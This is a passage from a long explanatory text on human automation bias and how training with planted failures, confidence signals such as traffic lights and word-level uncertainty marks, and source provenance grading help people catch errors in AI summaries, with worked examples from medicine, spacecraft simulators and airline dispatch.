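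There is no sign in Chanda and colleagues' figures that the Lahore course made physicians unusually resistant to AI errors. In their dermatology study, physicians gave up a correct answer in about 35% of the cases where the AI was wrong. In Lahore, flawed advice prevented a correct diagnosis in about 29% of cases, or about 41% if it affected only the physicians who consulted ChatGPT. This comparison is weak evidence, because the tasks were very different and the dermatology physicians had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

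Skitka's experiment is still the best direct comparison. Explaining automation bias to students reduced their commission errors, but telling them to verify did not. This suggests that a course's content matters, and that an instruction to "evaluate critically" may not be enough.

### What a general course leaves out

General AI courses seem to teach people how to get useful work out of an LLM. Prompting is the clearest example, since a physician who enters the whole case will probably get a better answer than one who enters two symptoms. But the American researchers pointed out that hospitals could buy ready-made prompts and build them into their systems, which would leave more of the 20 hours for other things. Prompting skill didn't protect physicians from wrong advice in the second Lahore trial, because the researchers had already prepared the recommendations.

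A general course also teaches that LLMs make mistakes, but that warning applies equally to every recommendation, so it gives physicians no reason to doubt one more than another. The resulting trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity. Physicians need to know where their system tends to fail, and instructors could start with the 31% of cases in which physicians outperformed GPT-4o. If the AI often misses red flags, an instructor can show several examples and teach physicians to list the red flags in a case themselves, then check whether the AI's diagnosis accounts for each one. A hospital would have to update these examples when it changed models, because the new model might fail in different ways.

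Physicians also need practice in catching wrong advice and a way to find out how often they miss it. A hospital could use the Lahore design as the final exam, giving each physician 20 invented cases with AI recommendations and putting errors into four of them. It would count both the errors the physician accepted and the sound advice the physician rejected, so that no one could pass by rejecting everything. A quiz about how LLMs work can't measure how often physicians miss errors, and neither can a certificate of attendance, even if it satisfies a legal duty to train staff.

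## Training with an aid that fails

Besides warning people about wrong advice, a course can give them some and let them discover that it is wrong. The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this with engineering students in a simulated control room. They told all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail, and some students also saw it fail during practice.

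### A simulated spacecraft

The students looked after a spacecraft's life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, the aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed what to do, and the student sent a repair order. Students also had to write down a reading every minute and click a symbol whenever it appeared, so they had reasons to hurry.

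A student could check the aid's diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the past four minutes. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer could record which readings the student opened. For each diagnosis, the researchers worked out which readings would confirm or refute it. They scored the student on the share of those readings opened before sending the repair order, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

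In the group's first experiment, with 24 students, those who received wrong diagnoses from the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard the warning. Yet five of the 24 (about 21%) still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, as Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). Five errors are too few to show whether the practice prevented any. Even if four of the five students had only heard the warning, chance could explain the difference. The experiment is decent evidence that experiencing failures makes people check more, but it leaves open whether they follow wrong advice less often.

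### When the aid stays silent

An aid can also fail by missing a fault. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 23 students on the same simulator. During practice, one group's aid missed two of the ten faults, while the other group's aid caught all ten. To make sure that the first group noticed the misses, an experimenter told them after every 20 minutes how well they had detected faults. In the 100-minute test, the aid missed the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

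| | Only heard the warning | Also met missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute with no alarm showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

The practice clearly helped students when the aid was silent, but not when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost equal numbers in each group. In the first experiment, by contrast, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the gauges more often when the aid was silent.

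In Lee and See's terms, these students had high specificity, because they distrusted the function that had failed and kept trusting the other. A designer would want this, but it means that a course has to include both kinds of failure. A dispatcher who has practised only on mistranslated notices may be no better at noticing that the AI has left a notice out.

The group that had only heard the warning improved sharply between the first unannounced fault and the second. These students seem to have learned about as much from one real miss as the others had learned from practice, but on a spacecraft or an airliner, the first miss may cause an accident.

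### How long the lesson lasts

In a later, larger experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students an aid that carried out the repair itself once the student confirmed its diagnosis. The first diagnosis of the session was wrong for half of the students. All of them received a wrong diagnosis at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct ones.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
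|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

This is the best evidence that experiencing a failure of the aid reduces commission errors as well as increasing checks. Two years earlier, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Two students still followed the wrong diagnosis, so the totals don't contradict that conclusion, but a reduction of this size would be well worth having.

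The benefit may not last. Almost the whole difference came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the failure. After 20 correct ones, or about two hours, the groups were nearly level. The effect of the number of correct diagnoses was not statistically significant, but with only 11 errors in all, an effect would have been very hard to detect. The benefit for checking lasted better. Over the two hours, students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered. No one in these experiments was tested again after a month.

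More checking also turned out to be an imperfect goal. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to refute it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked these five what the readings had shown, four could not report them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. In an earlier experiment with 56 students, 11 of the 18 who followed a wrong diagnosis had also opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on readings that didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it moved on at their usual pace.

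Clicking on the source is therefore weak evidence that someone checked it. An airline that judged its dispatchers by how often they opened the official text would count these students as careful.

### Evidence that nobody points out

Most people who use AI at work get no practice with planted failures and have to learn from results. Experience alone protects them poorly, since wrong AI suggestions make both beginner and expert radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI was wrong if they were shown the evidence.

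In two experiments, 223 physicians treated imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as not very sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

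| | "Highly sensitive" | "Not very sensitive" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: gave the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: judged effectiveness (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: gave the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: judged effectiveness (0 to 100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The 105 physicians in the first experiment also rated the AI's reliability. Their ratings averaged 3.65, where 3 was neutral and 4 was "somewhat reliable". Physicians who rated it higher did not follow its labels any more closely, which is another sign that people's stated trust in an aid reveals little about how much they rely on it.

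The physicians' own decisions helped make the labels look right. In the first experiment, an average physician treated about 27 of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 17 of the others, so about 19 patients recovered in the first group and 14 in the second. A physician who noticed only that more "highly sensitive" patients recovered would have concluded that the AI was right. To see the mistake, the physician had to compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients under each label, which meant tracking four rates over 60 patients. One of those rates came from only about three patients, because the physician treated nearly all of the "highly sensitive" ones.

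Vinas and colleagues treat this as a failure to learn from available evidence. That seems a little harsh for the labels in the first experiment. With so few patients, chance alone would make the recovery rates of the two treated groups differ by about 11 points on average, so even a physician who kept perfect tallies could not have ruled out a modest real difference. The second experiment is more worrying, because the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw them recover as often as the treated ones, yet still judged the drug fairly effective. Nobody had told the physicians that the AI might be wrong or whether anyone had validated it. The researchers think a label such as "experimental" might have made the physicians weigh the outcomes more seriously.

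The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but feedback probably explains much of the difference in results. In the spacecraft simulator, a wrong repair left the warning light red, so a single event showed that the diagnosis was wrong. No single patient could show that a label was wrong, because 30% of treated patients stayed ill anyway.

A dispatcher's ordinary work gives even less feedback on the AI's mistakes. If an AI summary leaves out a weight limit on a taxiway, the aircraft will usually take another taxiway or be light enough, and the flight will land on time. The dispatcher then has one more good result to credit to the AI. For dispatchers to learn from the AI's mistakes, someone has to compare the summaries with the official notices and tell them what the AI got wrong.

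### Planted weapons in baggage X-rays

Airports give their baggage screeners feedback of this kind with threat image projection. During normal screening, the software occasionally inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Whether the screener stops the bag or lets it through, a message then reveals that it contained an artificial weapon. Screeners might otherwise work for years without seeing a bomb, and the prevalence effect would lead them to miss a larger share of the few that came.

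Some of the best evidence for the principle comes from a laboratory study, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). Wolfe and colleagues found that several attempts to make people more alert to rare targets failed, but short bursts of retraining worked when they contained many targets and gave full feedback. People then kept up their detection through long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. They had become more willing to report a target rather than better at seeing one, so some of the gain would come with more false alarms.

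This supports threat image projection only indirectly, because airports scatter the planted images through the shift instead of showing them in bursts. Airport records can't show whether the method sustains detection of real weapons. They show how often screeners catch the planted images, but screeners may learn what those images look like, and real bombs are too rare to calculate how often screeners catch them.

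### Teaching where a model goes wrong

Planted failures teach people that an aid can fail. Researchers have also tried to use "onboarding", the introduction people get before they start using an AI, to teach them where it fails. In 2019 Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed pathologists who were about to use an AI for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the same things about the AI as they would about a new colleague, such as its strengths and weaknesses and whether its diagnoses tended to be strict or lenient.

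In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tested a procedure for teaching people when to rely on an AI. Their software looked for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and an LLM described each group in words. Users then practised on examples from those groups and received feedback. The practice raised accuracy by about 5% when the task was to spot traffic lights in blurred road scenes. It did not clearly help people answer questions with a chatbot's assistance, a task closer to reading AI summaries.

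That disappointing result is a reason for caution about how much a list of known weaknesses can help. People may find it easier to learn that a model misses traffic lights at night than that it misreads notices containing "unless". But dispatchers, unlike the chatbot's users, can settle the matter in a few seconds by checking the official text.

### A course for one dispatcher

Suppose an airline dispatcher plans 15 flights a shift with a system that summarises notices and sorts them by priority. A training course might take a day, followed by ten minutes of practice a week. Nobody appears to have tested such a course as a whole, and the evidence for its parts varies a good deal.

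| Part of the course | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Reading notices without the AI first | Inference: all the Berlin students first practised without the aid, so its effect is unknown |
| A list of permitted and forbidden uses | Inference, though pathologists asked for similar information |
| Practice on wrong summaries | Tested in the spacecraft simulator, not on text |
| Practice on missing notices | Tested in the spacecraft simulator, not on text |
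| Writing down what the source says | Inference from students who looked without noticing |
| Named triggers for opening the source | Inference |
| Short weekly practice with planted errors | Tested on visual search, not on text |
| Retraining after a model change | Inference |

The day starts with about 20 official notices and no AI. The Berlin students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand, and without that skill they could not have made sense of the gauges.

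The instructor next goes over the list of permitted and forbidden uses. The dispatcher may use the system to put a notice into plain English with the official text open beside it, to group notices about the same airport, and to find a half-remembered notice. The dispatcher may not use it to confirm that a runway or approach is available, to convert times, or to decide whether a weight or wingspan limit applies to the aircraft. The dispatcher also may not ask it whether anything else affects the flight, because the only way to check a "no" is to read every notice. The instructor should show an example of the system failing at each forbidden use, since people forget rules taught without examples.

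To practice spotting wrong summaries, the dispatcher works through 40 notices from the airline's own routes, eight of which have a faulty summary. After each decision, the screen shows whether the summary was right and highlights the words in the official text that confirm or contradict it. To practice spotting omissions, the dispatcher prepares ten flights, each with a list of 60 notices. For four of the flights, the AI has listed a relevant notice among the low-priority items or left it out of the summary. The dispatcher again gets feedback immediately after preparing each flight.

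The instructor should tell the dispatcher that these error rates are far higher than in real work. Otherwise the dispatcher may leave the course believing that a fifth of all summaries are wrong, and spend time on needless checks. The instructor should also count the correct summaries that the dispatcher rejected. A score from one day is only a rough estimate. A dispatcher who catches 18 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from 68% to 99%.

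During practice, the screen should cover the summary while the dispatcher types a key detail from the official text, such as when a closure ends. This is meant for people like the three students who reported a normal nitrogen flow because the aid had led them to expect it. Typing details this way would be tedious for every notice in real work, but might be tolerable for runway closures.

Triggers tell the dispatcher when to open the official text. The list for pilots, given earlier, applies here too, and a dispatcher needs a few more:

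- the notice replaces or cancels another one, because the summary may still describe the old version;
- the notice contains a limit on weight, wingspan or runway length;
- a crew asks about the notice.

Each trigger is something the dispatcher can see on the screen or in the flight plan. "Open the source when in doubt" would be a bad trigger, because a fluently written mistake raises no doubt. A reminder beside every summary would probably fail too, as the word "Verify" did when it appeared beside every instruction in Skitka's experiment.

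The weekly practice is a smaller version of the exercise, using the previous day's notices and two or three planted errors. The near-equal results after 20 correct diagnoses in Berlin suggest that one day of training may wear off quickly. Planting errors in live briefings, as airports do with X-rays, would be too risky because a false runway closure might reach a crew before anyone could remove it. A screener's computer can remove a false gun from the picture in a second.

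An airline could test this training by giving half its dispatchers the practice with failures and the other half only the warning, then putting one wrong summary into a simulated shift a month later. If the error rates were like those in the larger Berlin experiment, the airline would need about 130 dispatchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer if each dispatcher saw several wrong summaries.

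When the supplier changes the model, the airline should run the new one on a saved set of notices, including those the old one got wrong, and have experts compare the results with the official text. If the new model makes the same kinds of mistakes, a short message to the dispatchers is enough. If it makes different ones, such as dropping conditions where the old model confused time zones, the dispatchers need new practice before the airline switches over. The Berlin students who had learned to watch for an aid that stayed silent were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis, so training on time zones may not help dispatchers notice a lost "unless". The contract should require the supplier to announce model changes in advance, because otherwise the airline can't test the new model and retrain dispatchers in time.

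## Confidence signals: coloured lights, marked words and scores

A course can teach a dispatcher that AI summaries tend to drop conditions such as "unless", but the dispatcher still won't know which of today's 60 summaries has dropped one. Designers therefore add confidence signals, which are marks, colours, words or numbers that show how likely an output is to be right. Users can then check the doubtful outputs and spend less time on the others. A signal helps only if it separates right outputs from wrong ones reasonably well and users respond to it by checking.

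### Where a score comes from

An LLM gives every possible next piece of text a probability before it picks one. Software can record the probabilities of the chosen pieces and use them to score each word. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) averaged the log probabilities of a word's pieces, converted the average back into a probability and subtracted it from 1.

Suppose a model writes "28L" in two pieces, "28" with a probability of 0.99 and "L" with a probability of 0.5. The formula averages across both pieces and gives an uncertainty of 30%. This understates the uncertainty about "L", the one letter that identifies the runway, which is 50%.

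A more basic flaw is that word probabilities measure how likely the model is to choose a word, rather than whether the statement is true. If "closed" and "shut" are both right, the model may split the probability between them and give each a middling score. It may also give the wrong runway a probability close to 100% if it has misread the notice. The weather displays had a similar flaw when they showed the age of the picture instead of the age of the radar scan.

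A simpler method is to prompt the model to rate its confidence. This works with any model and can score a whole answer or each step of an argument. However, Villavicencio and colleagues note that models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers.

Software can also ask a model the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the score. *NOTAM-Evolve* chose its answers by this kind of vote. A mistake the model makes every time would get a high score.

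Finally, other models can rate the output. They should catch some mistakes specific to the model that wrote it, but models trained on similar text may make many of the same mistakes.

Omissions are a problem for all four methods. Word probabilities can't flag the laboratory comment that the ward summary left out. Generating the summary five times won't help if all five leave the comment out. A second model could catch the omission if it had the laboratory report and a specific instruction to look for missing warnings. If it had only the summary, it would probably give the two plausible sentences about potassium a high rating.

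### How to test a score

Scores are calibrated if they match the share of outputs that turn out to be right, so that about 80% of the outputs marked 80% are right. To test this, a hospital could collect 1,000 summaries with their scores, have experts judge each one without seeing the score, and then compare the share judged right with the scores in each range. Each range would need a fair number of summaries because the share varies by chance. Even in a group of 200 with a perfectly calibrated score of 80%, it could fall anywhere between about 74% and 86%.

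If the test shows that summaries marked 95% are right only 80% of the time, the supplier can have the software display 80% instead. That fixes the average, but a calibrated score can still be useless. If 90% of a system's outputs are right and it marks every output 90%, the score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user decide which outputs to check. The score also needs to differ between right and wrong outputs.

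A score that passed the test can be wrong on new material. Suppose the hospital tested 80 summaries of routine reports, of which 90% were right, and 20 of complex reports, of which 40% were right. The software gave every summary a score of 80%, which was correct on average. On a ward where half the reports are complex, only 65% of the summaries will be right, but the screen will still show 80%. An update to the model can also make the scores wrong. A hospital should repeat the test on its own records, and again after each update.

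### What red and green are worth

Colours are easier to read than percentages, but their meaning also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong. A light turns red for 8 of the wrong outputs and 9 of the 90 right ones, and stays green for the rest. Then 8 of the 17 red outputs (47%) are wrong, compared with 2 of the 83 green ones (2.4%).

This is a fairly good light. A user who checked only the red outputs would do 17 checks instead of 100 and could find 8 of the 10 errors. But the light marks the other two errors as reliable, and without it the user would have no particular reason to trust them.

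The meaning of a warning light depends on how common errors are. The table is based on a light that turns red for 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, whatever the error rate.

| Share of all outputs that are wrong | Share of red outputs that are wrong | Share of green outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 18% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |

If only 2% of outputs are wrong, about six in seven red lights are false alarms, and users may learn to ignore the lights, as Parasuraman and Riley found with other alarms. The designer can reduce false alarms by moving the cut-off, but then more errors will get a green light.

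Whether a user should check a green output depends on how much time an error would waste. The half-minute check described earlier finds 80% of errors. With no light and 10% of outputs wrong, it is worth doing if an error would waste more than about 6 minutes. That threshold is about 26 minutes for a green output and a little over one minute for a red one. If an error would waste 15 minutes, the user should therefore check only the red outputs. If it would waste an hour, the user should check both, and the light affects at most the order of checking. These figures may overstate the light's value, because errors in green outputs have already got past one check and may be harder for people to find too.

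In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own accuracy. The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident, and give people the uncertain cases along with its prediction. This makes sense for routine fact-checking, because a person who barely looks at the confident cases adds little to them. But an airline could not sensibly apply the policy to runway closures if 2.4% of the summaries marked green were wrong.

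A light can still help someone who checks badly without it. The user in the earlier table accepted 6 of the AI's 10 wrong answers and caught the other 4. Even if the light made this user accept every green output without looking, the user would catch more errors than before if they caught at least 5 of the 8 marked red.

### Traffic lights for physicians in Lahore

In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group in Lahore found that AI-trained physicians did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong. The group then tested whether a traffic-light signal would help, and posted the trial as a preprint in June 2026. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each case, but the researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

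One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. Qazi and colleagues report that the second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, it was about 15 points for each. On the same assumption, the loss from wrong advice in the 2025 trial was about 28 points per case, so the signals may have recovered about half of it. But the two trials used different models, and the interval runs from a tenth of the loss to nearly all of it.

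The trial can't show which signal helped, because the same physicians saw the accuracy figure, the rating and the light. The accuracy figure was the same for all six cases, so it could only have made physicians more or less suspicious of all the advice. But with half the advice wrong, general suspicion would probably have raised scores too. A hospital whose AI is wrong in 5% of cases would want the benefit of the light without the general suspicion, which would lead physicians to reject good advice. Comparing scores on the three cases where the advice was sound would help to settle this. If physicians who saw the signals did as well on those cases as physicians who didn't, they were probably not just rejecting more advice.

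To separate the effects of the two components properly, the researchers would need four groups of physicians: one given only the accuracy figure, one given only the case ratings, one given both and one given neither. Judging by the precision of this trial, if each component produced half the gain, they would need about 400 physicians for an 80% chance of detecting either effect.

The result also depends on how often the lights were right. The trial's registration, written before the trial began, gives the rule for choosing the colours but not how often they were right. According to Qazi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the three ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange from there to just under 100%, and green at 100%. Green lights still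 came with a standard safety warning.

Under this rule, green requires complete confidence from all three models, so it was probably rare. That is a sensible precaution, because few errors would then be shown in green. But most sound advice would be orange, as would some wrong advice. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 85% and the models rate a wrong diagnosis at 95%, 95% and 70%. The average is about 87%, so the light is orange, even though one model's rating was well below the benchmark. Using the lowest rating would turn the light red, but it would also cause more false alarms. Averaging also does not correct overconfidence that all three models share.

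The lights may have been more accurate in the trial than they would be in a hospital. GPT-5.1 generated the advice and was also one of the raters, but the researchers had inserted the errors. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, which it is more likely to miss. Half the advice in the trial was also wrong, so a red light was far more likely to be justified than it would be on a ward, as the table above shows.

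These are reasons to doubt that a hospital would see the full 7.6 points. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a signal can protect trained physicians from wrong advice, something 20 hours of instruction had not reliably done.

### Marks on words, arguments and whole answers

A single light for a recommendation doesn't show which part of it is doubtful. Marking the doubtful words seems better, and Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people in the United States who didn't work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini's written answers, four of which were wrong. They could follow links in the AI's answer or search the web before deciding.

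The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw plain answers. Another saw a bar with the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The researchers call this relation-level uncertainty. The fourth saw answers whose words had a red background, which was darker where the model's uncertainty was higher.

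| | No marks | Whole answer | Each argument | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | No significant change | 31.8% | No significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No significant change | 24.7% | No significant change |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Word marks raised agreement with the AI by 5.6 percentage points, or a little under half a question per person. The increase was only just statistically significant, and it was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. People accepted 57.3% of the AI's wrong answers with word marks and 51.7% without them.

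The researchers suggest that marks on individual words reassure people about the rest of the answer. This seems plausible, because when a few words are dark red, the unmarked ones look as if they have been checked, like outputs with a green light. But a model can give every word in a false sentence a high confidence score, which would leave the whole sentence unmarked.

Scores on each argument did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but they cut link clicks by nearly half. Some participants seem to have used the diagram instead of checking, and one explained that the AI tool had already summarised the key information. Since the scores came from the same model as the answer, these participants were relying on the model to check its own answer.

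The experiment doesn't show that the level of detail caused these differences. The word marks came from probabilities, while the other scores came from the model's own statements, and only one group got a diagram of arguments for and against. People in that group might have checked less even without scores on the diagram. The researchers defend this design by saying that each level of detail needs a different method in real products. That makes the experiment a fair test of the three displays as a whole.

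None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The scores were probably not very good, because the researchers deliberately took them from current methods without adjusting them, and several participants noticed that the AI's certainty did not match the quality of its answers. The questions were also hard enough that checking often failed. One participant who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions right. The displays might work better for a pilot, who can settle a doubt about a runway by opening the official notice, than for a person with no medical training, who may read three websites about a rare disease and still not know the answer.

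### Colours compared with decimals

Converting a score into a colour also discards information, and the cut-off determines what is lost. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to act as customer service staff for a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, an AI ranked eight standard replies, and the participant chose one. About half the participants saw a traffic light beside each reply, and the rest saw a decimal between 0 and 1.

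For two emails, the AI ranked a wrong reply first and the right reply second. In one, the wrong reply scored 0.50 (a yellow light) and the right one 0.24 (a red light), and 84% of the people shown lights chose correctly, compared with 96% of those shown decimals. In the other, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43 (both yellow lights), and 88% of the people shown lights chose correctly, compared with 66% of those shown decimals.

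The likely explanation is that two yellow lights favoured neither reply, so people read the email and decided for themselves, while the decimals still ranked the wrong reply higher. In the first case, the red light steered some people away from the right reply. If the designer had set the boundary between yellow and red at 0.20 instead of somewhere above 0.24, both replies would have been yellow there too.

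Two emails are too few to establish this, and they differed in difficulty. The groups also differed on a third email, where the AI's first choice was right, and the researchers couldn't explain that difference. No group worked without a signal, so the study doesn't show whether either version was better than none. It does suggest that designers should test the cut-offs on cases the AI gets wrong, because moving a cut-off slightly could change whether a score looks like approval or a warning.

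### What the user should do next

An accurate signal can still leave the user unsure how to respond. An orange light in the Lahore trial meant "continued vigilance is needed", which a busy physician could read as anything from a second glance to a full review. The captain of the Nova Cura would have had the same difficulty with the letter U on the ship's chart.

| Signal | What the user learns | What the user still has to decide |
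|---|---|---|
| Colour | The score is above or below a cut-off | What to check, unless the organisation has a rule for each colour |
| Word, such as "probably" | The output is somewhat doubtful | How doubtful it is, and what to check |
| Number | The chance that the output is right, if the score is calibrated | Whether that chance justifies a check, and what to check |
| Marked words | Where the model hesitated | Whether the doubt is about a fact or only about wording |
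| Standing disclaimer | The system can be wrong | Which outputs to check, and how |

With a numerical score, pilots can apply a stricter cut-off where an error would be more serious. A 5% chance of error is acceptable in a notice about a distant crane but far too high in one about a runway closure. Few people will do that calculation 60 times before a flight. The airline could instead set a stricter cut-off for runway notices and attach a plain rule to the colour, such as "open the official text whenever the light is red".

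Designers shouldn't assume that users will respond equally to two phrases that express the same uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did.

Some workplace evidence also suggests that people adjust to confidence expressed in words. Rao (2026), in *Decision Support That Respects Human Judgment*, studied technologists who checked the quality of CT scans with an AI that gave its confidence in verbal bands and a short reason for each recommendation. How often they overrode the AI varied with its stated confidence. The study took place at one site and had not been peer reviewed. Rao reports fewer errors with the AI, but because the study compared it with no AI, it can't show how much the verbal bands contributed.

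A standing disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes, check important information", is the weakest of these signals because it appears beside every output. In the example with 100 outputs, a user who sees only the disclaimer must still assume a 10% chance of error for each one, whereas with the light the chance is either 47% or 2.4%. Skitka's ineffective "Verify" label was the same kind of signal. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, many people who saw plain answers checked them anyway because they already knew that AI makes mistakes.

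Disclaimers sometimes help. In a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues, cited by Villavicencio and colleagues, statements about an LLM's limitations reduced excessive trust. A disclaimer that gives an error rate would also be more informative than the usual sentence. The benchmark accuracy in the Lahore trial was a disclaimer of this sort, although accuracy on standard test questions may differ a good deal from accuracy on a particular hospital's patients.

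Some researchers have tried to connect the signal to an action. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses long AI answers, which may contain more doubtful points than the reader can check. The researchers first watched 12 people read AI-written biographies, accounts of historical events and explanations of science. The readers' doubts went beyond single words. One reader noticed that an astronomical object was first seen in 1054 in one part of a text and first detected in 1968 in a later part. Each date might look fine alone, so marks on individual words could easily miss the contradiction. Readers also struggled to decide how much of the text a doubt covered.

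The researchers then built U-Lens, a system that lists doubtful passages in order of priority. For each one, it explains the concern and offers possible responses. Eighteen people used both U-Lens and a display with ordinary confidence cues to check long answers, with a limit on how much checking they could do. With U-Lens, they checked more efficiently, divided their effort better and reported a lower workload.

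Those are encouraging results from a small study. It compared U-Lens only with other confidence cues, so it doesn't show how people would have done with plain text. A priority list could also have the same side effect as a green light if readers assume anything not on it is safe.

For some errors, the software can give the user a specific reason to check without estimating confidence. Laboratory comments are usually in their own field, so ordinary software could detect the comment on the potassium report and show it beside the AI summary, with the message "The laboratory added a comment to this result." A doctor who sees that message knows to read the comment. An orange light beside "Potassium is high at 6.1" might only prompt the doctor to check the number, which matches the laboratory's report.

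## Showing where a statement comes from: intelligence reports and research answers

The message "The laboratory added a comment to this result" would point the doctor to one line of the source. A designer can do something similar for every sentence of an AI text by showing its provenance, the record of where it came from. Intelligence analysts have done this by hand for decades, because one page of their work may combine a satellite image, an intercepted phone call and a rumour from an informant.

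### Grading the source and the information separately

NATO forces grade a report with a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Other sources confirm it |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
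| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth unknown |

A grade of B3 means that the source has usually been right but that this item is only possibly true. It is plausible, but no independent source has confirmed it. An officer might send a drone to look at an arms depot based on a B3 report, but shouldn't bomb the depot on that evidence alone.

The two grades can differ, because a trusted informant may pass on gossip and a habitual liar may report something that three other people confirm. With one combined grade, like the one on a sea chart, the reader couldn't tell which part was weak. F and 6 mean that nobody has enough information to judge, as the letter U does on the Nova Cura's chart, so they are not the worst grades.

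When an LLM summarises a B3 report, the grade still applies to the informant and his information, but the reader also needs to know how often the LLM misstates its sources. An LLM that nobody has tested on such reports would deserve an F, however well it writes. If the summary leaves out the B3, the reader can't tell an unconfirmed report from an established fact.

AI summaries can also make information look better confirmed than it is. Suppose an analyst reads an informant's report, then finds the same claim in two AI summaries. The claim now seems to have three sources, which would justify a rating of 1, but both summaries may have drawn on the same informant. The analyst would see this only by opening links from the summaries to their sources.

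### Directive 203 applied to an AI summary

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its rules for analysts' reports are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Agencies must train their analysts in these standards every year. Three of them deal with sources of unequal reliability:

- **Sources.** Analysts should identify the sources behind a judgment and describe what affects their quality, such as the age of the information, the source's access to it and any motive to deceive.
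- **Uncertainty.** Analysts should say how likely an event is, how confident they are in the basis for that judgment, and why. The directive fixes the meaning of the terms for likelihood. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, for example, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%.
- **Facts and judgments.** Analysts should make clear which statements report intelligence and which are their own assumptions or conclusions.

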